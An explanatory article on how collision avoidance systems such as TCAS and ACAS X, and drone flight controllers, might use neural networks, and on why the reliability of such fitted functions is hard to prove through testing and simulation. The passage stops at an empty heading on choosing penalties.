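# Machine Learning for Aircraft Collision Avoidance and Drone Control: How Reliable a Fitted Function Must Be, and How That Is Assured

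## What do collision avoidance and drone control systems do, and where does machine learning enter?

An aircraft collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks likely within the next minute or so, recommends or commands a manoeuvre to prevent it. A drone's flight controller reads the drone's sensors and sets the speed of each motor hundreds of times a second. Mathematically, each system is a function that takes a list of measured numbers (distances, angles, speeds) and returns a manoeuvre or a motor command. A computer evaluates this function repeatedly during the flight, using fresh measurements each time.

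Engineers can produce such a function by writing rules by hand, deriving a control law from physics, or computing a large table of answers before the aircraft takes off. With machine learning, they instead take a general formula with many adjustable constants and tune the constants until the outputs match a set of examples. This tuning tends to make the formula right on average rather than everywhere, which is a concern because a wrong output can destroy an aircraft.

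### The layers that keep aircraft apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, divides the job of keeping aircraft apart into three layers. The first, strategic conflict management, happens mostly before take-off, when planners design the airspace and limit how much traffic enters it. For example, eastbound flights take odd altitudes and westbound flights even ones (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). The second is separation provision, in which air traffic controllers instruct aircraft to keep a minimum distance apart. Around small airfields without a controller, pilots do this themselves by sight. The third, collision avoidance, handles conflicts that the first two layers fail to prevent. If it também fails, only luck can prevent a collision, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European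 air traffic management organisation.

The last layer is an airborne system designed to work independently. It does its own tracking without relying on the controller's radar or the aircraft's navigation equipment, so a mistake on the ground need not carry over into the cockpit. Uncrewed aircraft have nobody on board to look out of the window, so they need electronic "detect and avoid" equipment. This equipment has to take over some of the work of keeping aircraft spaced apart, as well as the last-minute escape.

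The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system in question, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid. If the intruder also has a system, the two aircraft coordinate by radio. The one with the lower identity code chooses first and sends the other a restriction such as "Do Not Climb".

Airliner systems give two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory warns the crew that another aircraft is close, while a resolution advisory recommends a manoeuvre, such as a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min. Research papers on uncrewed aircraft usually shorten "resolution advisory" to "advisory" and include "clear of conflict", which means no manoeuvre is needed. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists five advisories for horizontal conflicts: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision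 Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 vertical advisories besides clear of conflict.

### TCAS and its rules

Most airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Two mid-air collisions in California, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led the United States to require it. Other countries followed, and EUROCONTROL estimates that at least 25,000 aircraft carry the current generation, TCAS II.

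TCAS measures danger in time rather than distance, an idea that John Morrel of the Bendix Aviation Corporation proposed in 1956. It divides the range to the intruder by the speed at which that range is shrinking, which gives roughly the time until closest approach. For an intruder 5 nautical miles away, that time is 60 seconds at a closing speed of 300 knots but only 20 seconds at 900 knots, so TCAS has to alert at a much greater distance when the closing speed is higher.

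The rest is a chain of if-then rules, which Katz and colleagues set out in simplified form. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines at constant speed and issues an alert if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance fall below set thresholds. To choose between up and down, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after an assumed five-second delay while the pilot reacts, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach. Then it projects every advisory in that direction and selects the gentlest one that gives the required separation. In their example, the required separation is 400 ft and the better direction is down. Slowing or stopping the climb would not give enough separation, but descending at 1,500 ft/min would, so TCAS advises that rather than a descent at 2,500 ft/min.

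The real logic has many more rules, and some were added after accidents. Version 7.0 had a gap: when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other's altitude, it failed to reverse an advisory that was no longer working. This could happen if one crew ignored its advisory. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend although its TCAS advisory was to climb, while the other crew followed its own advisory to descend. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. Version 7.1 added a reversal rule for such cases. When both aircraft have the system, the rule reverses an advisory only if at least 4 seconds remain before closest approach and at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory. European law made version 7.1 compulsory for all large civil aeroplanes in December 2015.

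Part of that delay comes from the difficulty of revising hand-written rules. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one rule or threshold can affect both collision risk and the rate of unnecessary alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even a small change needs a lot of analysis.

### ACAS X and its table

In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began funding ACAS X, a successor to TCAS that replaces the central chain of rules with a table. For each possible situation, the table stores a score for every available manoeuvre, with lower scores being better. Engineers compute these scores in advance by optimising over a probabilistic model of how the two aircraft might move. In flight, the system takes new measurements about once a second. Because sensors are imprecise, it looks up several possible situations, whereas TCAS works from a single best estimate. It interpolates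 between stored entries where necessary, averages each manoeuvre's scores according to how probable each situation is, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest average.

This changes the designers' job. With TCAS, they write the decisions themselves and then simulate the results. With ACAS X, they instead specify how bad each outcome is (very bad for a collision, slightly bad for an alert, somewhat worse for a reversed alert), and the optimisation works out the decisions. Updating the logic means uploading a new table. Some work is still done by hand. Tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating simulation and adjustment, and the system still adds some penalties during the lookup, for example to suppress descend advisories close to the ground.

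ACAS X is a family. The scope text of the standard for uncrewed aircraft, which the standards retailer GlobalSpec reproduces, describes a common design with hardware, surveillance and threat logic tailored to different users. These are the main members:

| Member | Intended for | Advisories | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners and other current TCAS users | Vertical | DO-385A, June 2023 (first edition 2018) |
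| ACAS Xu | Uncrewed aircraft, mainly larger ones | Vertical and horizontal | DO-386, December 2020 |
| ACAS sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft, wingspan under about 15 m | Vertical and horizontal | DO-396, December 2022 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and other vertical take-off aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | In draft in mid-2026 |

An optional extension of Xa, called Xo, handles special procedures such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. The variants differ because they serve different aircraft. Drones often climb too slowly to avoid a collision by vertical movement alone, so Xu and sXu can also command turns. According to *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022), Xu also has alerts for remaining well clear of other traffic, and sXu provides for small drones to track one another over a direct link.

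ACAS Xr is intended for the widest range of aircraft. RTCA's *SC 147 TOR Rev 21* (2024), the terms of reference for the responsible US standards committee, includes crewed and uncrewed rotorcraft and air taxis in its scope. The need for it became clear in January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington even though TCAS had worked as intended. EUROCONTROL expected the standard by autumn 2025, but it was delayed. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, released a draft for comment in March 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026), and RTCA's *FAA PMC Report June 2026* (2026) still listed the American version without a document number.

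TCAS is therefore no longer the only system that satisfies the law. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025), large turbine aeroplanes can meet the collision avoidance requirement with either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. The requirement does not apply to uncrewed aircraft. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) accepts ACAS Xa and three versions of TCAS II in US airspace. A bill in Congress would require the FAA to write a rule mandating ACAS Xa on the aircraft that must now have TCAS, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026).

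None of this involves a neural network. Standardised ACAS X uses lookup tables, and neural versions of it are a research topic. Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped develop ACAS X, describe compressing the table with neural networks as something recent work has explored. They expect that certifying systems with learned components will require new regulatory processes.

### The control loops of a drone

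A collision avoidance system sends its advisory to a pilot or an autopilot, which must then carry it out. On a multirotor drone, this requires demanding computation. The usual design has four or more rotors with fixed-pitch blades. It does not level itself, and it can move sideways only by tilting so that part of its thrust points sideways. Designers therefore nest control loops, with each loop setting the target for the one inside it.

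Suppose the drone hovers one metre to the left of where it should be. The position loop compares the estimated position with the desired one and works out the acceleration needed to close the gap, which determines a tilt angle and a total thrust. This loop typically runs 50 to 100 times a second. The attitude loop takes that tilt as its target, compares it with the tilt indicated by the drone's motion sensors, and works out how hard to twist the airframe. It runs at perhaps 250 times a second, and an inner part that tracks the rate of rotation often reaches 1,000. Software then divides the thrust and the twist among the rotors, and a small electronic controller on each motor holds the rotor at the requested speed, correcting it thousands of times a second. The rates differ between autopilots, but the inner loops are always faster, because each loop works properly only if the one inside it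 has more or less caught up before the next target arrives.

A correct output must therefore also arrive on time. Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Computing on the Fly*, a report on drone computing, that even small variations in delay can destabilise flight. ACAS X makes about 60 decisions in a one-minute encounter, while a control loop running 1,000 times a second makes 60,000.

### Neural networks, training and inference

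A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, its parameters. It consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum $z$ through a fixed function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) that function is $\max(0, z)$: positive sums go through unchanged and negative ones become zero. A network with one layer of such units computes

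$$f(x) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs and the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ hold the parameters. Deeper networks repeat the inner step.

Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a corner. The graph of every ReLU network is similar, with many flat pieces that meet at creases. Within each piece the network is a linear formula, which makes it possible to prove things about the network.

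Training means fitting the parameters. Given $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$, a training program measures the mismatch, for instance as the average squared error

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2,$$

and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, many thousands of times. Drawing the best straight line through a cloud of points is the same exercise with two parameters. Inference is one run of the finished function on one new input, with the parameters frozen. Since $L$ is an average, a very large error on one rare example hardly shows if the errors on a million common ones are tiny.

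### Where learning enters

Researchers have put fitted functions into these systems in three places, and the main difference between them is where the right answers come from.

One use of machine learning is to copy a known decision table. The table has an entry for every combination of situation and advisory, and it must fit in the aircraft's computer. A neural network trained on the entries can replace the table and use less memory. Researchers can check the network entry by entry because the table records the right answer for every stored situation. This makes it an unusually clear-cut test case, and Katz and colleagues note that the compressed ACAS X tables became one of the first applications of neural network verification, which means proving mathematically what a network will output.

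Machine learning is also used to recognise aircraft and obstacles in sensor data. TCAS finds other aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that reply to its signals. Gliders and ultralights may not have one, and a transponder can also stop working. In 2006 a business jet over Brazil was flying with its transponder off, without its crew knowing, so the TCAS of an oncoming Boeing 737 could not detect it. The two collided and all 154 people on the Boeing died. Cameras and radar can pick up such traffic, but nobody knows how to write a formula that turns the pixels of an image into an aircraft's distance and direction. Neural networks can learn the task from images that people have labelled, but the right answer is known only for those images, and no collection covers every sky and background. Another difficulty is that learned perception software rarely has a guaranteed worst-case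 running time, as Butler and colleagues point out.

Learning can also produce or correct the flight commands. A cautious design keeps a conventional controller and adds a network, trained on recorded flights, to correct for effects such as the extra lift a rotor gains close to the ground. Bolder designs replace one or more of the control loops with a network. There is usually no list of correct motor commands to copy, so designers often turn to reinforcement learning, in which the network flies a drone in a simulator, a formula scores each flight, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the score. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* covers the same method in collision avoidance, where the network learns its own policy instead of copying a table, so the situation doesn't have to be divided into grid cells. Katz and colleagues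 caution that such techniques are often brittle and need careful tuning before the resulting logic is safe.

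## How reliable must these systems be, and can testing show it?

Katz and colleagues estimate that jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once per 650 million flight hours. Jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so that is roughly one collision every nine years. Since 1970, jet traffic has grown eightfold while the collision rate per hour has fallen by a factor of nearly 100. General aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, has about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours in the United States. Its rate is higher partly because its pilots often rely on seeing each other and few of their aircraft carry collision avoidance equipment.

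The jet figure depends on airspace design, controllers, pilots' eyesight and TCAS together, so it can't be used to judge any one of them. It also rests on very few midair collisions. Before the one near Washington in January 2025, no jet airliner anywhere had been in one for nine years. With so few accidents, nobody could tell from the counts whether a new version of TCAS was better than the previous one, so engineers measure TCAS separately, in simulation.

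### The risk ratio

Simulations usually count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. This lets the simulator treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. Fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision, by the estimate that Katz and colleagues cite. The standard measure of a collision avoidance system is its risk ratio:

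$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter, with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter, without it})}$$

The risk ratio is the risk with the system divided by the risk without it, so it is 0 for a perfect system, 1 for a useless one, and more than 1 for a harmful one. TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it (a risk ratio of about 0.125) and about 62 if both have it and both crews comply (about 0.016).

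*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) describes the simulation of 500,000 encounters at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that produced these factors. With version 7.1, the risk ratio was 12.29% against an intruder without TCAS and 1.59% when both aircraft had it. The simulated crews began to respond five seconds after each advisory and accelerated at a quarter of a g. When one of two equipped crews ignored its advisories, the ratio rose sixfold, to 9.61%, so the factor of 62 depends heavily on how pilots respond.

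The risk that remains with a collision avoidance system is the risk ratio multiplied by the risk without it. In the US data, an aircraft had an encounter about once in 61 flight hours, and about 0.3% of encounters would have become NMACs without TCAS. That makes one NMAC per 20,000 flight hours without the system, and one per 1.2 million with it on both aircraft. (These figures include light aircraft flying by sight, so they aren't comparable with the jet record.) A last layer of protection that fails in one or two of every hundred real conflicts is therefore still very valuable, even though its failure rate is nowhere near as low as one in a billion encounters.

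### Missed threats, needless alerts and induced collisions

A collision avoidance system can miss a threat, alert when there is none, or cause a collision. The risk ratio combines the misses with the induced events, but Espindle and colleagues report them separately. Of 10,000 encounters that would have ended in an NMAC without TCAS, 128 still do when both aircraft have version 7.1 and both crews comply. TCAS also induces 31 NMACs in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. If one crew doesn't respond, 534 of the original NMACs remain and TCAS induces 427.

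An induced NMAC can happen when the prediction behind an advisory turns out wrong, for example when the ownship starts to descend and the intruder above it then descends as well. This kind of error deserves special attention in a system that uses a fitted function, because a wrong manoeuvre can do harm even in encounters that were going to end safely, which are far more numerous than those in which a wrong "clear of conflict" does harm.

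TCAS often issues needless alerts when an aircraft is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 ft below another, because it has no information that the climb is about to stop. Such alerts distract crews, and crews who get too many of them may stop trusting the system. Designers can nearly always make a system miss fewer threats by having it alert earlier and more often, so its miss rate should be judged together with its alert rate. In FAA simulations, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and issued 65% fewer alerts compared with TCAS, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Washington accident. No ACAS Xa system was yet in service, according to the same report.

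### Überlingen and Washington

On the night of the 2002 Überlingen collision, a single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled part of the ground-based conflict warning. He noticed the conflict late and instructed the crew of one aircraft, a Tupolev airliner, seven seconds before its TCAS advised the opposite. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories, which were compatible. The Tupolev crew manoeuvred against its advisory, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories. In its 2004 report, Germany's accident investigation bureau blamed the late detection and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre. It also criticised incomplete and contradictory rules on what pilots should do when TCAS and the controller disagree. Procedures now give TCAS priority.

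The gap in version 7.0's reversal logic may also have contributed. Espindle and colleagues note that European analysts had discovered it by modelling in early 2000, more than two years before the accident. The gap was probably also a factor in a near-collision between two airliners over Japan in January 2001. Simulation had revealed the flaw in time, but the correction came years after the accident.

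The crew of an Army helicopter in Washington told the controller they could see a regional jet about to land, and the controller let them keep clear of it by eye. About 20 seconds before the collision, after a conflict alert had sounded in the tower, he asked again whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) explains that someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds at that moment, blocking part of the instruction. The two aircraft collided at about 278 ft, killing all 67 people on board.

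Only the jet had TCAS. A simulation that the NTSB (2026) presented at its board meeting shows that the jet's crew got a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact but no instruction to manoeuvre. TCAS suppresses these instructions, called resolution advisories, below 900 ft during a descent. Its designers chose that limit because aircraft waiting on the ground were setting off alerts in aircraft coming in to land. Many transponders can now transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. When the investigators simulated the accident with ACAS Xa and a lower limit, the risk of collision fell by more than 90%. They still blamed the accident mostly on other factors, especially a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and too much reliance on pilots seeing each other.

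In Washington TCAS worked as designed, and over Überlingen its first advisories were sound. Checking its output against its specification would not have revealed the problem in either case. Likewise, checking a neural network against the decision table it copies would not reveal gaps in the table, because even a perfect copy has the same gaps.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes say that a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people in it, must be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as an average probability of no more than $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The European guidance known as AMC 25.1309 explains the number. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. New designs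 should do no worse, so all their systems together get a budget of one in 10 million. The guidance then assumes, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gives each an equal share:

$$10^{-6} \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

Each catastrophic failure condition may occur no more than once per billion flight hours. The allowance for the whole aircraft is about 100 times larger, and less severe failures have looser limits. People often quote the limit without saying that it applies to each condition separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives it as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

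This figure applies only indirectly to collision avoidance, because losing the system in mid-flight does no harm unless a conflict follows. Analysts have still used it to judge flaws in TCAS. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported on a European study estimating that the weaknesses in version 7.0 carried a risk of one mid-air collision every three years in European airspace. That is $2.7 \times 10^{-8}$ per flight hour, more than 25 times the tolerable rate for equipment hazards. The figure applies more directly to a flight controller. If a learned controller sets the motors of a passenger-carrying aircraft and nothing can override it, a bad enough run of outputs is a catastrophic failure at any point in the flight. A small drone over empty fields doesn't need to meet such a strict standard.

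### From flight hours to single decisions

It is tempting to divide the hourly allowance by the number of inferences. A system that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so each could fail with a probability of at most

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{3600} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-13}.$$

A flight controller running 500 times a second makes 1.8 million decisions an hour, so the allowed probability of failure is about $5.6 \times 10^{-16}$ per decision. No test set could confirm failure rates this low. A billion test inputs without an error would still fall thousands of times short of confirming the earlier figure and millions of times short of confirming this one.

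The division gives the right answer only if every wrong output destroys the aircraft and errors strike independently, and neither is true.

Most wrong outputs do no harm. If an advisory is wrong for one second while the intruder is still 40 seconds away, the next one has time to correct it. A wrong motor command at 500 Hz lasts two milliseconds, during which a heavy rotor barely changes speed. Other components may also catch the error. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Other software checks the network's confidence and whether the runway's corners make geometric sense, and compares the resulting position with satellite navigation. Because of these safeguards, the safety analysis allowed the network one failure per 10,000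 approaches.

The assumption that failures are independent does not hold for a trained network. A worn-out pump fails at a random moment, and a second pump will probably still be working. A trained network, however, always returns the same output for the same input, and usually a similar output for similar inputs. Its errors therefore fill whole regions of the input space, and an aircraft that enters one of these regions may stay there for many decisions in a row.

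Suppose a network gives a wrong advisory in one second of flight out of every million. If the errors were independent, an aircraft would get one about every 278 hours, nearly always on its own and soon corrected, and the chance of 20 wrong advisories in any given 20 seconds would be $10^{-120}$. If the same errors all occurred in one type of encounter, which takes 20 seconds to fly through, the aircraft would meet it only about once in 5,600 hours, but would then get 20 wrong advisories in succession, easily enough to cause a collision. The network's average accuracy is the same in both cases. A backup computer running a copy of the network would not help, since it would give the same wrong advisories, as would the network on every other aircraft in the fleet.

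A more useful requirement therefore limits how often a sequence of errors ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) or a crash, per encounter or per flight hour. Average accuracy over single inputs can't give that rate.

### How long a test would have to be

Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that a system runs for $T$ hours without one. The probability of such a clean run is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

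$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

By the rule of three, if a system runs for $T$ hours without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/T$ per hour. Showing a rate below $10^{-9}$ therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need some 340,000 years. All the world's jets together would need 40 years at their present 75 million hours a year. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the software changes, the earlier hours strictly no longer count, because they were flown with a different program.

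Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and explained why two alternatives don't avoid it. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but the last few bugs appear so rarely that observing the trend takes about as long as the original test. The second is redundancy. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But that independence has to be shown, and measuring how often the programs fail together takes as long as the original test. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program went through a million tests and failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. There is even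 less reason to assume independence for two networks trained on the same examples, because any gap in the data affects both.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion from the side of belief, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Imagine an observer who starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate and then watches $T$ hours pass without a failure. By Bayes' rule, this observer should give the system a probability of

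$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

of surviving another $t$ hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the next 1,000 are an even bet, and the chance of lasting a billion is about one in a million. An observer who is more confident than that must have brought the confidence from somewhere else, such as a careful development process or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence is worth something, but not that anyone can turn it into a number as extreme as $10^{-9}$. Their practical advice is to avoid designs that need so much from a single program.

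Both papers' arguments are hard to fault, but they apply to testers who don't examine the program's internals and wait for it to fail in normal use. Collision avoidance engineers can partly get around this limit by skipping the uneventful hours of flight and simulating only the dangerous minutes.

### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation testing begins with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. The US model that Espindle and colleagues used draws on nine months of radar data, covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. One part of the model generates a plausible starting situation, with two aircraft, their speeds and their altitudes, and another generates how they move from second to second. The simulator can then run each encounter twice, with and without the system under test. An encounter lasts about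 a minute but represents 61 hours of flying, so 500,000 encounters represent about 30 million flight hours.

That is a large saving, but the estimate is only as accurate as the encounter model. With TCAS version 7.0 and an unequipped intruder, the risk ratio was 12.46% in the US model and 23.1% in a European one, so the reduction in risk falls from a factor of 8 to about 4. This is probably because the European model has more intruders that are climbing or descending, and TCAS has more trouble predicting their altitude. The US model also omits some encounters. Its lowest altitude band starts at 1,000 ft above the ground, which excludes an encounter like the one in Washington, and it includes only two aircraft at a time. Running more simulations reduces the statistical error but doesn't add the missing encounters or correct the model's description of the traffic.

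Very low probabilities need another trick. To estimate a probability $p$ to within about 10% by plain random sampling takes roughly $100/p$ samples, or 100 billion for one in a billion. Importance sampling gets there sooner by generating dangerous encounters far more often than they occur and then giving each a smaller weight. If $p(x)$ is the natural probability density of encounter $x$ and $q(x)$ is the density the simulator actually uses, the estimate from $n$ encounters is

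$$\hat{P}(\text{NMAC}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{NMAC in encounter } i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

An encounter that the simulator generates 100 times too often is given a hundredth of the weight. Espindle and colleagues drew 95% of their encounters from those with a planned horizontal miss distance below about 500 ft. They got the same baseline as plain sampling, 0.0030 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per encounter, with a fraction of the samples.

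The weak point is the choice of $q$. They based theirs on the failures of TCAS 7.0 in a trial run of a million encounters. A neural network may fail in other encounters, perhaps ones that look harmless and that this $q$ rarely produces. The estimate would then probably be too low, and the spread of the results might not reveal the error. Katz and colleagues describe a method that adjusts $q$ over several rounds, but it too must sample some failures, or at least near misses, before it can concentrate on them.

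Durand and colleagues tested their runway detector with a related method, which uses the results of each simulated test to help choose the next. They stopped after only 33 rounds, as this was an illustration, and estimated a failure rate of $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$, 58 times the permitted rate. The map of failures suggested using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. Their example varied only two quantities, the distance and the angle of approach, and a method like this becomes much harder to rely on as the number of quantities grows.

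Adaptive stress testing searches for individual failures instead of estimating the failure rate. A reinforcement learning program controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as the intruder's turns, the pilot's delay and the sensor noise. It receives a reward for causing an NMAC and a penalty for each improbable event it uses. The search produces a set of the most likely failures it could find, which designers need in order to fix them. Katz and colleagues report that collision avoidance was one of the method's first applications. However, a search that finds no failures may just have been a poor search, and even a long list of failures doesn't show how often any of them would happen.

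The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight-test campaigns. By the rule of three, even no failures in all 279 would only have shown a failure rate below about 1% per encounter. The flights were mainly useful for checking the simulator against real aircraft and learning what pilots thought of the alerts. Once a system is in service, aircraft broadcast every resolution advisory, and analysts on the ground collect them. Through this monitoring, Europe kept finding new cases of the reversal flaw on passenger flights between 2001 and 2005.

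## What function does a collision avoidance system compute, and why is it hard to fit?

ACAS X computes a score for each advisory in the current situation, using a table that a computer optimised in advance. Some features of the table are hard to fit, and a neural network must reproduce them to replace the table.

### The encounter as a Markov decision process

The optimisation starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything that affects the probabilities of the next.

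*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version that issues only vertical advisories. Its state has five variables: the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest horizontally, and the current advisory together with the seconds left until the pilot responds. The actions are "clear of conflict" and six advisories to climb or descend. Some advisories are available only after others. For example, the system can advise a descent at 2,500 ft/min only to strengthen an earlier advisory.

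The movements of both aircraft are partly random. In each second, an aircraft that isn't following an advisory receives a random vertical acceleration with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², about a tenth of a g. The pilot's delay can be random too. In the simplest model, every pilot responds after exactly five seconds. In a more realistic one, the pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding in each second, which also gives an average delay of five seconds, but one pilot in six takes ten seconds or longer. ACAS X uses a random delay of this kind, according to Katz and colleagues. The optimised system gives alerts in the last five seconds if the delay is random, but not if it is always five seconds, because the pilot would then respond too late for the alert to help.

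The penalties put all the outcomes on one scale. In the 2011 model, the penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), 0.01 for an alert, 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthened advisory. A reward of 0.0001 for every second without an advisory favors ending alerts once the danger has passed. With these values, preventing one NMAC justifies up to 100 alerts.

### Working backwards from the collision

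The score of an advisory should include its later consequences as well as its immediate penalty. Dynamic programming, a method from the 1950s, calculates this with the equation

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$, $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward (negative for a penalty), and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state will be $s'$. The last factor is the score of the best advisory in that next state. An advisory's score is therefore its immediate reward plus the average score of what follows, assuming the system chooses the best advisory at each later step. Some authors store costs instead, which reverses the sign. Papers on neural copies mostly use rewards, so higher scores are better from here on.

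The equation defines each score in terms of later ones, so the computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains this with a grid of altitude cells and time steps, and the example here is a small version with invented numbers. Suppose the ownship can be level with the intruder or a whole number of cells above or below it. When no time is left, being level is a collision and scores −1, and every other cell scores 0. Without an alert, the ownship stays in its cell with probability 0.5 and drifts up or down one cell with probability 0.25 each. A climb advisory subtracts 0.01 from the score at each step and shifts these movements up by one cell, so the ownship rises one cell with probability 0.5, and two or none with probability 0.25 each. A descend advisory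 subtracts the same amount and shifts the movements down by one cell.

With one step left and the aircraft level with the intruder, doing nothing scores $0.5 \times (-1) = -0.5$. Climbing or descending scores $-0.01 + 0.25 \times (-1) = -0.26$, which is the best score for this cell. If the aircraft is one cell above the intruder, climbing rules out a collision and scores −0.01. If it is two cells above, no alert is needed and the best score is 0.

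With two steps left and the aircraft level, the computer uses these results instead of looking at the collision again. Climbing now scores

$$-0.01 + 0.25(-0.26) + 0.5(-0.01) + 0.25(0) = -0.08.$$

Repeating the calculation for each cell and step gives the following scores:

| Steps left | Level: no alert | Level: climb or descend | One cell above: no alert | One cell above: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
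| 1 | −0.500 | −0.260 | −0.250 | −0.010 |
| 2 | −0.135 | −0.080 | −0.070 | −0.0125 |
| 3 | −0.046 | −0.037 | −0.027 | −0.014 |
| 4 | −0.0256 | −0.0275 | −0.0175 | −0.0159 |

With four steps left, the best choice is to climb if the ownship is one cell above the intruder but to wait if the two are level, even though being level is more dangerous. Random movement will probably carry the ownship above or below the intruder, and the system can then alert in the better direction. The real optimised logic also delays in this situation, whereas TCAS has no such rule. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

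Because each step reuses the previous step's result, the computer doesn't have to list the possible flight paths, which in the real problem outnumber the particles in the universe. Optimising an early ACAS X table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In a million simulated head-on encounters, the 2011 logic had 3 NMACs, compared with 169 for TCAS, and issued 31% fewer alerts. However, the simulation used the same model of aircraft movement as the optimisation, which favours the new logic.

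### Choosing the penalties

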